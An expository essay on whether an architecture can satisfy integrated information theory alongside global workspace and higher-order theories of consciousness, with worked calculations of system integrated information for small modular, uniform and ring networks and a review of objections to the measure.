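# Integrated Information and Modular Workspace Designs: Can One Architecture Have Both?

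## What integrated information theory, workspace theories and higher-order theories ask of a system

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, holds that a physical system is conscious if it has causal power over itself as a whole and cutting it into parts would reduce that power. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, holds that many specialised processes run side by side without consciousness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it reaches a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Higher-order theories focus on a part of the mind that represents what the rest of the mind is doing.

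These theories seem to call for conflicting designs. IIT favours a physical system that is hard to divide, whereas workspace and higher-order theories describe a division of labour among specialised parts, which seem easy to separate. A machine that satisfied all of these theories would need specialised parts without the weak connections that usually come with them.

Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, list IIT among the theories that agree with theirs because it also traces consciousness to highly integrated activity across the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. They use "integrated" to mean roughly "widespread and coordinated", but in IIT integrated information is a quantity that researchers calculate from a system's causal structure. For example, if a signal spreads throughout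 a system along only one-way connections, the activity is widespread but the system's integrated information is zero.

### From experience to causal structure

IIT starts from experience and works towards the physical world. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), which presents the current version of the theory, begins with the fact that experience exists and adds five properties that it takes to hold for every conceivable experience. Its example is someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience, with a white wall (information). It is one experience, because the person does not see the left half of the room separately from the right half (integration). It has borders, which include the whole visual scene but not the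 wall behind the person's head (exclusion). It has a structure, in which the body lies on the bed and the bed stands in the room (composition).

The theory then gives each property a physical counterpart. Albantakis and colleagues take physical existence to mean having cause–effect power, the ability to affect other things and be affected by them. A physical basis for consciousness must therefore affect itself. It must pick out one specific cause and one specific effect, and do so as a whole that can't be reduced to separate groups of units. A unit is the smallest element in the causal model, such as a neuron or a logic gate. The physical basis must also be one definite set of units, and its subsets must have overlapping causes and effects of their own.

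This step is an inference to a good explanation, as Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge, and it can be disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of epiphenomenalists, who hold that mental states have causes but no effects, and so can accept that experience exists while denying that it needs causal power. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic to IIT, concede in *Integrated information theory* that introspection does not make exclusion obvious, though they find it a reasonable assumption. Much of the trouble that modules cause for IIT comes from integration and exclusion together, so it depends heavily on exclusion, the less obvious of the two.

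A digital camera's sensor is a simple example of a system without integration. It has many photodiodes that each respond to light, and the resulting photograph contains a lot of information for whoever looks at it. But no photodiode affects any other, so cutting the sensor in half would not change how its parts affect one another. The sensor as a whole therefore has no integrated information.

For systems whose parts do interact, the measure is **system integrated information**, written φs. Researchers first describe the system with a transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of each next state when they set the system to each possible current state. They then consider the ways of cutting the system into parts and calculate how much of its causal power over itself each cut would destroy. The minimum partition is the cut that destroys the smallest share of what a cut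 of that kind could destroy, and φs is the amount lost at that cut. Dense wiring on both sides of a weakly connected boundary therefore does little to raise φs. Albantakis and colleagues describe integrated information as "highly sensitive" to fault lines, boundaries across which parts interact weakly or in only one direction. This raises a concern about modules, because the edge of a module is an obvious place to look for a fault line.

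Many overlapping sets of units in the same network can have a φs above zero. IIT's exclusion rule keeps the set with the highest value, called a **complex**, and rules out every set that overlaps with it. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a network of three units, A, B and C. A and B together have a φs of 0.17, all three units have 0.13, and A alone has 0.06, so the complex is the pair A and B. The trio has some integration, but under IIT it is not conscious, and C becomes part of the background. The search then continues among the remaining units, so a large network may contain several complexes and none that spans it.

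**Structured information**, written with a capital Φ, is calculated only after a complex has been identified. Within a complex, some subsets of units have an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect of their own. These are "distinctions", and where their causes or effects overlap in a consistent way they form "relations". Φ is the sum of the integrated information of every distinction and relation. φs therefore determines the borders of a conscious system, while Φ measures how much consciousness there is inside them. The two don't necessarily rise and fall together, but they are easy to confuse. For example, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of theories of consciousness, describes Φ as what a system loses when it splits into parts, which is closer to φs.

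Barrett and colleagues raise two cautions that apply to every value of integrated information (Φ). The value depends on the system's current state as well as its wiring, so it changes from moment to moment. It also depends on the grain of the description, meaning which lumps of matter count as units, how long a time step lasts and what counts as a state. IIT uses the grain that gives the highest integrated information. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ still lacks a proper definition for real physical systems, and they point out that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers have exact values for small model networks, but only computable proxies for brains and other large systems.

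### The workspace design

Baars set out to explain how a nervous system that is parallel, enormous and mostly unconscious produces a stream of consciousness that is serial and can hold very little at once. He took his answer from artificial intelligence, where the groups around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed programs in which many specialised routines solved a problem together through a shared, short-lived memory.

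The passages from Baars's book in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) compare this memory to a classroom blackboard and a television station. Unconscious specialists compete or cooperate for access to it, and one that gains access can broadcast its information to every other specialist able to interpret it. Different processors take the lead for different jobs, with none in charge overall. Baars and Franklin (2003) add that the workspace also combines many competing and cooperating inputs, so information flows into it as well as out.

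In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of trying to recall ancient Chinese philosophers. One specialized process retrieves a name from memory without bringing German philosophers or rock bands to mind. Once you recall "Zhuangzi", the name is available to nearly all your specialized processes, so you can say it, type it, reason from it or picture the man.

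Baars's 1988 theory was psychological and made no claims about the cortex. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) proposed a neuronal version in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They divided the brain into two "computational spaces". One consists of specialised processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention, each with mostly local or medium-range connections. The other is the workspace, made up of neurons whose long-range connections link distant areas. Workspace neurons can amplify or suppress signals from particular processors. They are so extensively interconnected that only one pattern can be active in the workspace at a time, although several representations can coexist in the processors.

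To show that the scheme could work, Dehaene and colleagues simulated the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word in ink of a different colour (say, "blue" in green) and must name the ink colour. The network had four units for words, four for ink colours, four for spoken responses, and a set of workspace units. The direct connections from words to responses were stronger than those from colours, so reading the word was easy and needed no workspace activity. When the task switched to naming the ink colour, the network at first kept responding with the word. These errors raised a "vigilance" signal, and workspace units became active in one pattern after another. After about 30 trials of searching, the network settled on a pattern that boosted the colour units and damped the word units.

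Dehaene and colleagues' simulation is tiny, and they call it partial and incomplete. It shows that a workspace can re-route specialised processors without replacing them, but the researchers did not measure integration in IIT's sense.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, turned this account of mental effort into one of consciousness. They hypothesized that information becomes conscious when the neurons that represent it join a brain-wide state of coherent activity. The transition into that state is called "ignition". *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?* (Dehaene, 2026) reviews simulations in which a weak stimulus produces brief workspace activity that dies away. A stronger stimulus crosses a threshold, after which the workspace and the processors keep each other active through connections in both directions.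 While one item occupies the workspace, a second may go unnoticed, an effect called the attentional blink.

Some theories in the workspace family have no all-or-nothing threshold. Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain", on which information can be more or less widely available and there is no single workspace. A system of the kind Dennett describes might have no central hub.

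Dehaene's lecture also uses a car's low-fuel light to explain what the workspace is for. When the light comes on, one part of the electronics has the information and the rest carries on without it. A driver who notices the light can change route, cancel a stop or ask a passenger to look for a petrol station. In Dehaene's words, consciousness "evolved to break this modularity". Workspace theorists therefore want both specialised parts and a mechanism that overcomes the separation between them. This makes the clash with IIT less stark than it first looked, but it does not show that the mechanism produces the kind of unity that φs measures.

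### Monitors

Higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal set out in an early form in 1986, start from the observation that you can see a red apple without being aware that you are seeing it. As Chandaria and colleagues summarise the view, the state of seeing the apple is conscious if and only if you also represent yourself as being in that state. A higher-order design therefore needs first-order states, which are about the world, and something that represents those states.

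The car can serve again. Suppose the fuel gauge still reads full after 600 kilometres. A car with a monitor would compare the reading with the distance, mark the gauge as probably faulty and consult a second sensor. The gauge represents the tank, and the monitor represents the gauge. Dehaene proposes much the same equipment for machines: an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct, a detector for contradictions, and a link from that detector to a search for another way of getting the answer. Dehaene treats this self-monitoring as a separate level from global broadcast, so a system could have one without the other. (Many higher-order theorists would probably want something richer than a faulty-gauge flag before they called anything conscious.)

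The standard objection to higher-order theories is that they lead to a regress. If the higher-order thought that makes a state conscious must itself be conscious, it needs another thought above it, and the series never ends. If it need not be conscious, an unconscious thought somehow makes something else conscious. This counts against the theory's account of consciousness but doesn't affect the engineering, because unconscious monitors are possible. Baars and colleagues describe unconscious "critics" that monitor the workspace and interrupt when they detect a serious problem, such as a snake among the branches of a bush. Those critics send signals back, but the bare definition of a higher-order representation doesn't require that. A mechanism that only received signals would also satisfy it.

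### Three senses of "modular"

All of this makes "modular" a slippery word, and much of the apparent conflict depends on which sense a writer has in mind.

A **structural module** is a group of units with more or stronger connections to one another than to the rest of the network. You can identify one from the wiring alone. A **functional module** is a part that does a specialised job, such as recognising faces, however it is wired. **Encapsulation** is a module's insulation from information held elsewhere in the system, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor made it central to *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The classic example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after you measure them and find that they match, because the visual process has no access to what you have learned.

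A restaurant kitchen with eight cooks is functionally modular if each cook has a separate job, such as the grill, sauces or pastry. If all eight also talk to one another constantly, the kitchen is structurally about as non-modular as it could be. Dividing the cooks equally between two branches connected by a single phone line would create structural modules. These would not be functional modules if everyone cooked everything and talked constantly to the other three cooks in their branch. Encapsulation can vary separately from both kinds of modularity. A pastry cook in the first kitchen who hears every word but bakes strictly from the recipe card is encapsulated.

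For structural modules there is a standard score, Q, which the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It compares the share of connections that fall inside groups with the share that chance alone would put there:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here *m* is the number of connections in the whole network, *L*<sub>c</sub> is the number inside group *c*, and *d*<sub>c</sub> is the number of connection ends attached to units in that group. The squared term is the share of connections expected inside the group after random rewiring that keeps each unit's number of connections the same.

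In the two-branch restaurant, each branch has six pairs of cooks who talk, and the phone line adds one more connection, for 13 in all. Twelve of the 13 fall inside a branch, against an expected share of one half, so Q is 12/13 − 1/2, or about 0.42. In the single kitchen, all 28 possible pairs talk. Dividing those cooks into the same two groups of four gives a Q of −0.07, and no other division gives a Q above zero.

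The maximum possible Q depends on the number of groups. Two equal groups with no connections between them score 0.5, and ten such groups score 0.9. Researchers usually report the highest Q that any division of the network achieves, and a thorough search will find a high-scoring division even in a sparse random network, so a sound study compares its scores with those of randomised networks. More importantly for IIT, Q can't substitute for φs because it depends only on the pattern of connections. Two networks with identical wiring have the same Q, but their φs can differ a good deal if the units in one merely copy an input while those in the other combine several.

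Of these three senses of modularity, workspace theories need functional specialisation, and some insulation before broadcast comes with it. The processors of Dehaene and colleagues are modular in all three senses. They have specialised functions and occupy distinct regions with mainly local wiring, which "encapsulates" their information. The workspace neurons, however, are scattered through many brain areas in varying proportions and do not form a block of their own, and no workspace theorist has set a minimum for Q. The literature varies on encapsulation. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* presents the theory with modules that exchange information only along fixed or learned pathways, whereas Schwitzgebel notes that modularity in Fodor's full sense isn't required.

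### What the evidence has to settle

A fair test of whether modularity lowers integrated information would compare networks that have the same number of units and the same amount of wiring but differ in how modular they are. It would use a stated definition of modularity and report φs and Φ separately. It would also have to examine the physical units, since software with a workspace may run on hardware with a quite different causal structure.

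A system could be both highly integrated and functionally modular, even if structural modules turn out to reduce integration, provided that specialised parts can do their jobs without being only weakly connected to each other. One good example would be enough to show this, but exclusion makes it harder to say what counts as one. Suppose a tightly integrated core is surrounded by specialised processors. If the core alone had the highest φs, it would be the complex, and the processors would fall outside it, just as unit C did. The system would then be integrated in its core and modular outside it. A workspace theorist might accept that, since the processors are supposed to be unconscious. In a more demanding case, the specialised modules would be inside the complex, where each would keep its own job and any cut between them would lose a lot of integrated information.

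## How integrated information is calculated and why weak links lower it

For very small networks, you can calculate by hand how much integrated information a cut destroys. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) sets out the calculation of φs that IIT 4.0 uses. In 2026 Tononi's group added a step that doesn't change the role of weak links but drastically changes some other results.

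### Information before any cut

The simplest example is a pair of units, A and B, that copy each other imperfectly. At each step, each unit takes on the other's previous state with probability 0.75 and the opposite state otherwise. Both are currently ON. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) calculates φs for this pair and for larger rings of the same kind.

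The calculation starts from the transition probabilities. It assumes that each unit updates separately, so the probability of a joint state is the product of its units' probabilities. The pair therefore stays in ON, ON with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. If the system belongs to a larger network, Marshall and colleagues hold the outside units in their current states and treat them as background conditions.

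The next quantity is **intrinsic information**, which measures how strongly the system's current state favours one particular next state:

$$ii_e(s,\bar{s}) = p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(\bar{s}\mid s)}{p_e(\bar{s})}$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s̄* is a possible next state, and *p*<sub>e</sub>(*s̄* | *s*) is the probability of going from *s* to *s̄*. The denominator, *p*<sub>e</sub>(*s̄*), is the average probability of *s̄* over all the states the system could currently be in. Marshall and colleagues call the first factor selectivity and the logarithm informativeness. Informativeness is high when the current state makes *s̄* much more likely than average. Selectivity lowers the score if the system could easily end up in a different state.

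For the pair, the average probability of ON, ON is 0.25, so informativeness is log<sub>2</sub>(0.5625/0.25), or 1.17. Multiplying by 0.5625 gives intrinsic information of 0.658 ibits (intrinsic bits). The possible next state with the highest intrinsic information becomes the system's specified effect state, written *s*′<sub>e</sub>, and the rest of the calculation leaves out the others.

A similar formula covers the past:

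$$ii_c(s,\bar{s}) = p_c(\bar{s}\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(s\mid \bar{s})}{p_e(s)}$$

Now *s̄* is a possible previous state, and *p*<sub>c</sub>(*s̄* | *s*) is the probability that the system came from it. Bayes' theorem gives this probability, assuming all previous states were equally likely. The logarithm compares the probability of the present state given *s̄* with its average probability over all possible previous states. The previous state with the highest score is the specified cause state, *s*′<sub>c</sub>. For the copying pair, the cause side also comes to 0.658.

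### Making the cut

Marshall and colleagues cut a connection by replacing its signal with noise, so the receiving unit responds as though the sender were equally likely to be in any of its states. A partition, written θ, divides the system into two or more parts and cuts each part's inputs, outputs or both.

The cuts are directional because some units receive signals from the rest of the system but send none back. Cutting such a unit's connections in both directions would change its behaviour, so it would look integrated. Cutting only its outputs changes nothing, because it has none, so φs is zero. More generally, φs is zero unless every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediate units.

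The loss from a cut has the same form as intrinsic information, with the probability after the cut in place of the average:

$$\varphi_e(s,\theta) = p_e(s'_e\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(s'_e\mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(s'_e\mid s)}$$

$$\varphi_c(s,\theta) = p_c(s'_c\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(s\mid s'_c)}{p_e^{\theta}(s\mid s'_c)}$$

$$\varphi_s(s,\theta) = \min\{\varphi_c(s,\theta),\ \varphi_e(s,\theta)\}$$

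The superscript θ marks probabilities after the cut. The published version of the paper also sets negative losses to zero. Marshall and colleagues use the smaller of the cause and effect values because of IIT's principle of minimal existence, that nothing exists more than the least it exists. A system that strongly affects its own future but barely depends on its own past therefore gets its low cause value as its score.

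The last step is to find the minimum partition, written θ′:

$$\theta' = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{\varphi_s(s,\theta)}{N(\theta)}, \qquad \varphi_s(s) = \varphi_s(s,\theta')$$

*N*(θ) is the largest loss that a cut of that kind could cause in any network. It equals the number of possible connections the cut severs, whether or not the network has them. The loss is divided by *N*(θ) only to find the cut, and φs is the undivided loss for that cut.

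The copying pair can be cut in three ways. Cutting B's signal to A lowers the probability of ON, ON from 0.5625 to 0.375 and loses 0.329 ibits. Cutting A's signal to B does the same. Cutting both lowers the probability to 0.25 and loses 0.658 ibits. Dividing each loss by the number of possible connections cut, one for each of the first two cuts and two for the third, gives all three a score of 0.329. Marshall and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the largest undivided loss, so the pair's φs is 0.658.

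The number of cuts to search grows rapidly with the number of units. Tanabe counted 3 distinct cuts for two units, 150 for four and 510,313 for eight. Finding complexes requires repeating this search for every subset of the network.

### Three ways to wire four units

Marshall and colleagues compared three networks of four noisy units, A to D. A unit's state *u* is +1 when it is ON and −1 when it is OFF, and the probability that unit *i* is ON at the next step is

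$$p(\text{ON}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-3\sum_j w_{ji}u_j\right)}$$

where *w*<sub>ji</sub> is the weight of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*. The weights arriving at each unit add up to 1, so the networks differ in how they distribute their wiring and not in how much they have. All the units start OFF.

| Wiring | Weights | Minimum partition | φs | Share of intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
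| Symmetric | 0.4 around a ring, 0.3 in reverse, 0.2 to self, 0.1 to the opposite unit | Two neighbours from the other two, both directions | 0.3393 | 48.1% |
| Two strong pairs | 0.4 within a pair, 0.15 between pairs, 0.3 to self | One pair from the other, both directions | 0.1477 | 21.2% |
| Three units and a weakly attached fourth | 0.3 among A, B and C, 0.2 to and from D, 0.2 to self (0.4 for D) | D's outputs to the other three | 0.0628 | 10.0% |

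Dividing φs by the share in the last column gives each network's intrinsic information, which is about 0.71, 0.70 and 0.63. The networks therefore have nearly equal intrinsic information before any cut, and almost all of the difference in φs comes from the fault lines.

Before any cut, each unit stays OFF with probability 0.953. In the symmetric network, the minimum partition lowers this probability to 0.754 for two of the units and 0.821 for the other two. In the network of two pairs, the probability falls only to 0.876, because each unit gets most of its input from itself and its partner, so replacing the rest with noise has little effect on it.

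φs also falls by a larger proportion than the connection weights. The weights crossing the minimum partition add up to 1.8 in the symmetric network and 1.2 in the two pairs, a drop of a third, while φs drops by more than half. In the last network, the fourth unit's connections to the others are only modestly weaker, with two-thirds of the weight of the connections among the others, but this difference lowers the share to 10%.

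These are three hand-picked networks in a single state, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how strong it is in general. Every unit follows the same rule and none has a specialised function, so the examples cover only structural modules.

### Carving a network into complexes

Marshall and colleagues then applied the exclusion rule to a network of eight units. Units A to E form a ring with strong connections, each with a weight of 0.45, and some weaker internal ones. F is connected mainly to itself, while G and H are connected mainly to each other and are much noisier than the rest. Connections between these groups have a weight of 0.033.

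The search found three complexes: F alone with a φs of 0.49, the ring of five with 0.12, and the pair G and H with 0.06. The network's structural modules had become separate complexes, and no complex spanned them.

When the ring is built up one unit at a time, intrinsic information rises with each addition, but φs stays low through the first four units because there is always a cut that avoids the strong connections. φs rises sharply when the fifth unit closes the ring. Adding F, G or H after that raises intrinsic information further but lowers φs, because the new unit creates a fault line.

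### The most that a cut can destroy

Marshall and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from any cut, which they call Theorem 1. If the cut creates *K* parts, *S*<sup>(i)</sup> is one of them, and *X*<sup>(i)</sup> is the set of units whose signals to that part the cut severs, then

$$\max \varphi_s(s,\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |S^{(i)}|\,|X^{(i)}|$$

The vertical bars mean "number of units in". The sum is the number of possible connections severed, the same *N*(θ) as before. For example, separating two units from two others in both directions severs eight possible connections and can destroy at most 8 ibits.

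When a cut severs *x* binary inputs to a unit, it replaces the unit's response with an average over the 2<sup>x</sup> possible combinations of those inputs' states. One of those combinations is the actual one, so the average can't be smaller than the original probability divided by 2<sup>x</sup>. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the average is therefore at most *x*. Adding these bounds over all units gives the number of possible connections severed, and multiplying by selectivity, which never exceeds 1, can't raise the total.

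The same argument gives a tighter limit. If a sender has no actual connection to the receiving unit, averaging over the sender's states changes nothing, so that sender drops out of the count. For binary units, the loss over a cut therefore can't exceed the number of actual connections it severs. If three connections link two modules, severing them destroys at most 3 ibits, even if each module has thousands of internal connections.

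This is a limit on a cut and not directly on the system. The system's φs is the loss at the cut with the lowest normalised value, which may be a different cut with a larger loss. But the narrow cut still constrains the result. Suppose it severs *a* actual connections out of *N* possible ones. The minimum partition can't have a normalised loss above *a*/*N*, and in a system of *n* units no cut severs more than *n*(*n* − 1) possible connections, so

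$$\varphi_s(s) \le \frac{a\,n(n-1)}{N}$$

For two equal modules, *N* is *n*²/2 and the limit is slightly below 2*a*. With three connections between them, φs is therefore below 6, however large the modules are. The limit is much higher when the narrow cut separates one unit from a large group. If that unit has a single outgoing connection, *N* is *n* − 1 and the limit is *n*.

Rings are an extreme case. Tanabe proves that in a ring of three or more equally reliable copying units, the minimum partition severs exactly two actual connections. In a ring of seven, the cut severs 28 possible connections, of which only those two exist. So the loss at the minimum partition never exceeds 2 ibits, however long the ring is.

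Tanabe also compares two three-unit networks in which every unit has one input, one output and a reliability of 0.75. In the first network, the units form a ring. In the second, two units copy each other and the third copies itself. When all the units are ON, each possible next state has the same probability in both networks. The ring has a φs of 0.494, while the divided network has a φs of zero as a whole, although the pair inside it has 0.658. The comparison is nearly fair because the networks have equal numbers of units and connections, but complete separation is the most extreme form of modularity.

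### Dense wiring is not enough

A network without fault lines can still have low integrated information. Marshall and colleagues started with four units, all connected to one another, each with a different rule for responding to the others. The network is deterministic, and each state has exactly one possible predecessor. Its intrinsic cause and effect information are both 4, the highest possible for four binary units.

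They then made unit D noisy, so that it went into the expected state with probability 0.6 and the opposite state with probability 0.4. Both values fell to 1.95. In another variant, they removed the noise and gave D the same rule as A. Two different past states now led to the present one, which IIT calls **degeneracy**. The intrinsic cause information fell to 1.5 because the present state no longer determined which of the two came before it. The intrinsic effect information fell to 3.

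All three networks have the same all-to-all connections, so you can't tell them apart from a map of the wiring. The degenerate variant differs from the original only in that two units do the same job, which makes the comparison relevant to modular designs. In this example, at least, intrinsic information is higher when units specialise.

In the original paper, Marshall and colleagues concluded that a high φs requires high determinism. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, have since changed this. They argue that a fully deterministic system offers itself no alternatives, so it can't make a difference to itself. Their new quantity, intrinsic differentiation, is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability of the specified state, and it is zero when that state is certain. They rename the older intrinsic information "intrinsic specification" and define the new intrinsic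 information, *ii*(*s*), as the smallest of the differentiation and specification values for cause and effect. It then sets a ceiling on φs:

$$\varphi_s(s) = \min\{\varphi_c(s),\ \varphi_e(s),\ ii(s)\}$$

The deterministic network that scored 4 now has zero intrinsic information, so its φs is also zero. Its noisy variant scores higher, at about 0.74. A single unit that tends to stay in its current state reaches its highest φs, 0.427, when its probability of staying is 0.744.

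The fault-line results still hold under the new definition, and weak links affect φs in the same way. In all three of the four-unit networks in the table, the specified effect state has a probability of 0.823, which caps φs at about 0.280. The symmetric network's φs falls from 0.339 to that cap, and the other two networks' values don't change. Making connections more reliable no longer raises φs indefinitely. Tanabe finds that under this definition φs stays below 1 ibit for a ring of any length.

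### How high integrated information can go

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, look for the highest values any network could reach. The limit for φs is the largest number of possible connections a cut can sever, which is *n*(*n* − 1) for *n* units, or 12 for four units and 9,900 for a hundred.

The 2026 revision greatly lowers this limit. If the specified effect state has probability *p*, its differentiation is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*. Its specification can't exceed *np*, because the current state is one of the 2<sup>n</sup> states in the average. For any *p*, the smaller of the two is at most about 1.5 for four binary units or 4.5 for a hundred. A large complex can therefore have only a modestly higher φs than a small one.

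Φ depends far more on the size of the complex than φs does. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi show that a system of *N* units could have as many as 2<sup>(2<sup>N</sup> − 1)</sup> − 1 relations among its distinctions. That is 32,767 relations for four units and about 6 × 10<sup>76</sup> for eight. If a fault line breaks an eight-unit complex into two complexes of four, the maximum number of relations falls to about 65,000 in total. So the main harm from a fault line, in IIT's terms, may be that it shrinks the complex.

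These are maximum counts, and real networks may fall far short of them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi find that randomly wired networks lack the regularity needed for very high Φ, and that densely connected grids are better candidates.

They also prove that a whole and its parts can't all be maximally integrated. If a group of units has the highest possible integrated effect information over some set of units, no smaller group inside it or larger group containing it can reach its own maximum over any of those units. For example, if every unit perfectly copies itself, each unit reaches its maximum and every larger group scores zero. The theorem only rules out parts and whole all reaching their maximums at once, so specialised parts and an integrated whole could still both have substantial values. It also applies to the distinctions that go into Φ, not to the φs of competing complexes.

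### Objections to the measure

The 2026 revision is the latest of several. In *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, Griffith (2026) calculated the cause side of integrated information for the same two-unit networks under the 2008, 2014, 2023 and 2025 definitions, averaging over states. Two units that perfectly copy each other score 2, 2, 2 and 0. When one unit computes AND and the other OR, the scores are 0.88, 1.62, 0 and 0. The rule for complexes has changed too. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) counted a set as a complex if its φ was above zero and no larger set containing it had a higher value. One complex could therefore contain another, which exclusion now forbids.

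Among IIT's developers, Marshall and colleagues call the theory "a work in progress", and Mayner and colleagues say that each refinement is meant to bring the mathematics closer to the postulates. Some revisions fix real faults. For example, Griffith complains that the loss from a cut could exceed the intrinsic information available to lose, and the new ceiling prevents this. Still, the theory's exact numbers don't warrant much confidence, because revisions moved a network from the top score to zero within three years. It is safer to rely on the zero score for networks without two-way influence and on the effect of weak links, since the 2026 revision kept both.

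Griffith's deeper objection is that copying isn't integration. If a brain consisted of two identical hemispheres that only copied their states back and forth, information would never come together anywhere, and Griffith doubts that such a brain would have a single experience. Griffith's alternative measures use synergy, the information that several sources provide jointly and none provides alone, and they give the copying pair a value of zero. Griffith also describes IIT's answer, which is that each unit depends wholly on the other, so separating them changes everything. I think both ideas of integration are coherent and differ on whether exchanging a lot of information is enough to unite two modules.

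Normalisation is also open to question. Without it, the minimum partition would nearly always be a cut that severs few connections, because such a cut can destroy less. But the cut is then chosen by its normalised loss, while φs is the absolute loss, and the two can rank networks differently. The two strong pairs lose 0.018 ibits per possible connection at their minimum partition, and the network with the weakly attached unit loses 0.021. The pairs have the weaker fault line by that standard, yet their φs is more than twice as high. Marshall and colleagues reply that the relative value locates the fault line, while the absolute value measures what is lost there. That is a good reason to correct for the size of a cut, but it doesn't show that dividing by the number of possible connections is the only fair correction.

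Ties between cuts make the problem worse. The copying pair has a φs of 0.658 only because all three cuts tie and the rule selects the largest loss. Raising the reliability of one unit from 0.75 to 0.76 breaks the tie, so the minimum partition becomes a one-way cut and φs falls by about half, to 0.333.

IIT has a rule for each kind of tie. Albantakis and colleagues settle ties between cause or effect states by taking the state with the higher integrated information. Marshall and colleagues remove overlapping systems that tie for the highest φs, so that none of them is a complex. These rules make the answer definite but not stable. Exact ties are probably rare in nature, but they are common in the small symmetric networks that researchers like to study, so a large difference in φs between two such networks may reflect a switch from one cut to another.

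Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic problem. The calculation needs the probability of the next state given only the current one. At the levels of description researchers normally use, brain activity also depends on earlier states, so this probability has no unique value. The calculation also treats all states as equally likely at the start, which has no meaning for a quantity that varies continuously without fixed bounds, such as a neuron's voltage. Barrett and colleagues suggest that IIT may have to be rebuilt to use only the system's present state.

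Even then, they add, someone would have to prove that the resulting procedure is the only one consistent with the axioms. Mayner and colleagues partly address this by showing that the formula that multiplies selectivity by informativeness is the only one with a certain set of properties drawn from the postulates. Their result doesn't cover the normalisation or the rules for ties. φs is at least well defined for model networks with discrete states and no memory beyond the last step, because these networks avoid the problems with brains and voltages.

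## Exact results for small modular, uniform and lattice networks

For each major version of IIT, Tononi's group has calculated scores for a few small networks. Every set includes a modular network and one in which each unit has its own pattern of connections, and the modular network always scores lower. You can't compare scores across versions because the formula changed each time.

### Eight elements, wired three ways

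In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) measured integration by dividing a system into two parts and replacing each part's outputs in turn with random noise. The more varied the other part's responses, the more information could pass between them. Tononi looked for the division with the weakest exchange, after correcting for the size of the smaller part, and called the amount exchanged there Φ. This Φ is closer to today's φs than to today's Φ, because it doesn't involve distinctions or relations.

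A computer search then adjusted the connections among eight elements to maximize Φ, which reached 74 bits. Each element stood for a group of neurons that could fire at many levels, so Φ could exceed the 8-bit limit for eight ON/OFF units. In the resulting network, every element had a different set of connections and could reach every other element. When Tononi spread the same amount of connectivity evenly over all the elements, Φ was 20 bits. Dividing it among four independent modules gave four complexes of 20 bits each.

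The amount of wiring stays the same but the modules are completely separate, as in Tanabe's comparison of a ring with a divided network. The 74 bits are also the best result of a search, so they indicate how much specialisation can add, not how much it usually does.

Adding elements doesn't raise Φ if they form separate modules. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness. Tononi modelled it as three modules of eight elements, and each module formed its own complex with a Φ of 20 bits. In other simulations, smaller complexes connected in both directions formed one large complex with a high Φ. A modular network can therefore become integrated if its modules are connected well enough, although it may then no longer be very modular.

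### At most one bit for uniform networks

In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi studied networks of elements that either fire or stay silent. The eight-element network with the highest integrated information they found, 3.75 bits, consisted of AND gates, which fire only if all their inputs fired. The gates all follow the same rule, but Balduzzi and Tononi call them specialised because each has a different place in the wiring.

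The modular example had modules of four elements, each with connections to and from two other modules. The whole network scored 0.7 bits and each module scored 1.2 bits. The modules affected one another, so the parts can score higher than the whole even when they are not completely separate.

Uniform networks score low for a different reason. Balduzzi and Tononi show that expected φ is at most 1 bit, however many elements there are, when every element receives signals from all the elements, including itself, and they all follow the same rule. In one of their examples, each element fires if it received an odd number of signals. All the elements then do the same thing at every step, so their state shows only whether an odd or even number of them fired at the previous step, which is one bit of information.

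Square grids do better, but their φ grows slowly with the number of gates. An *n* × *n* grid of XOR gates, which fire if an odd number of their inputs fired, has a φ of *n* bits, so reaching 1,000 bits takes a million gates. This is because a cut down the middle affects only the connections along the boundary. A three-by-three grid of AND gates reaches at most 2.3 bits, compared with 3.75 for the irregular network with one gate fewer. Balduzzi and Tononi suggest adding long-range connections to link the interiors of the two halves.

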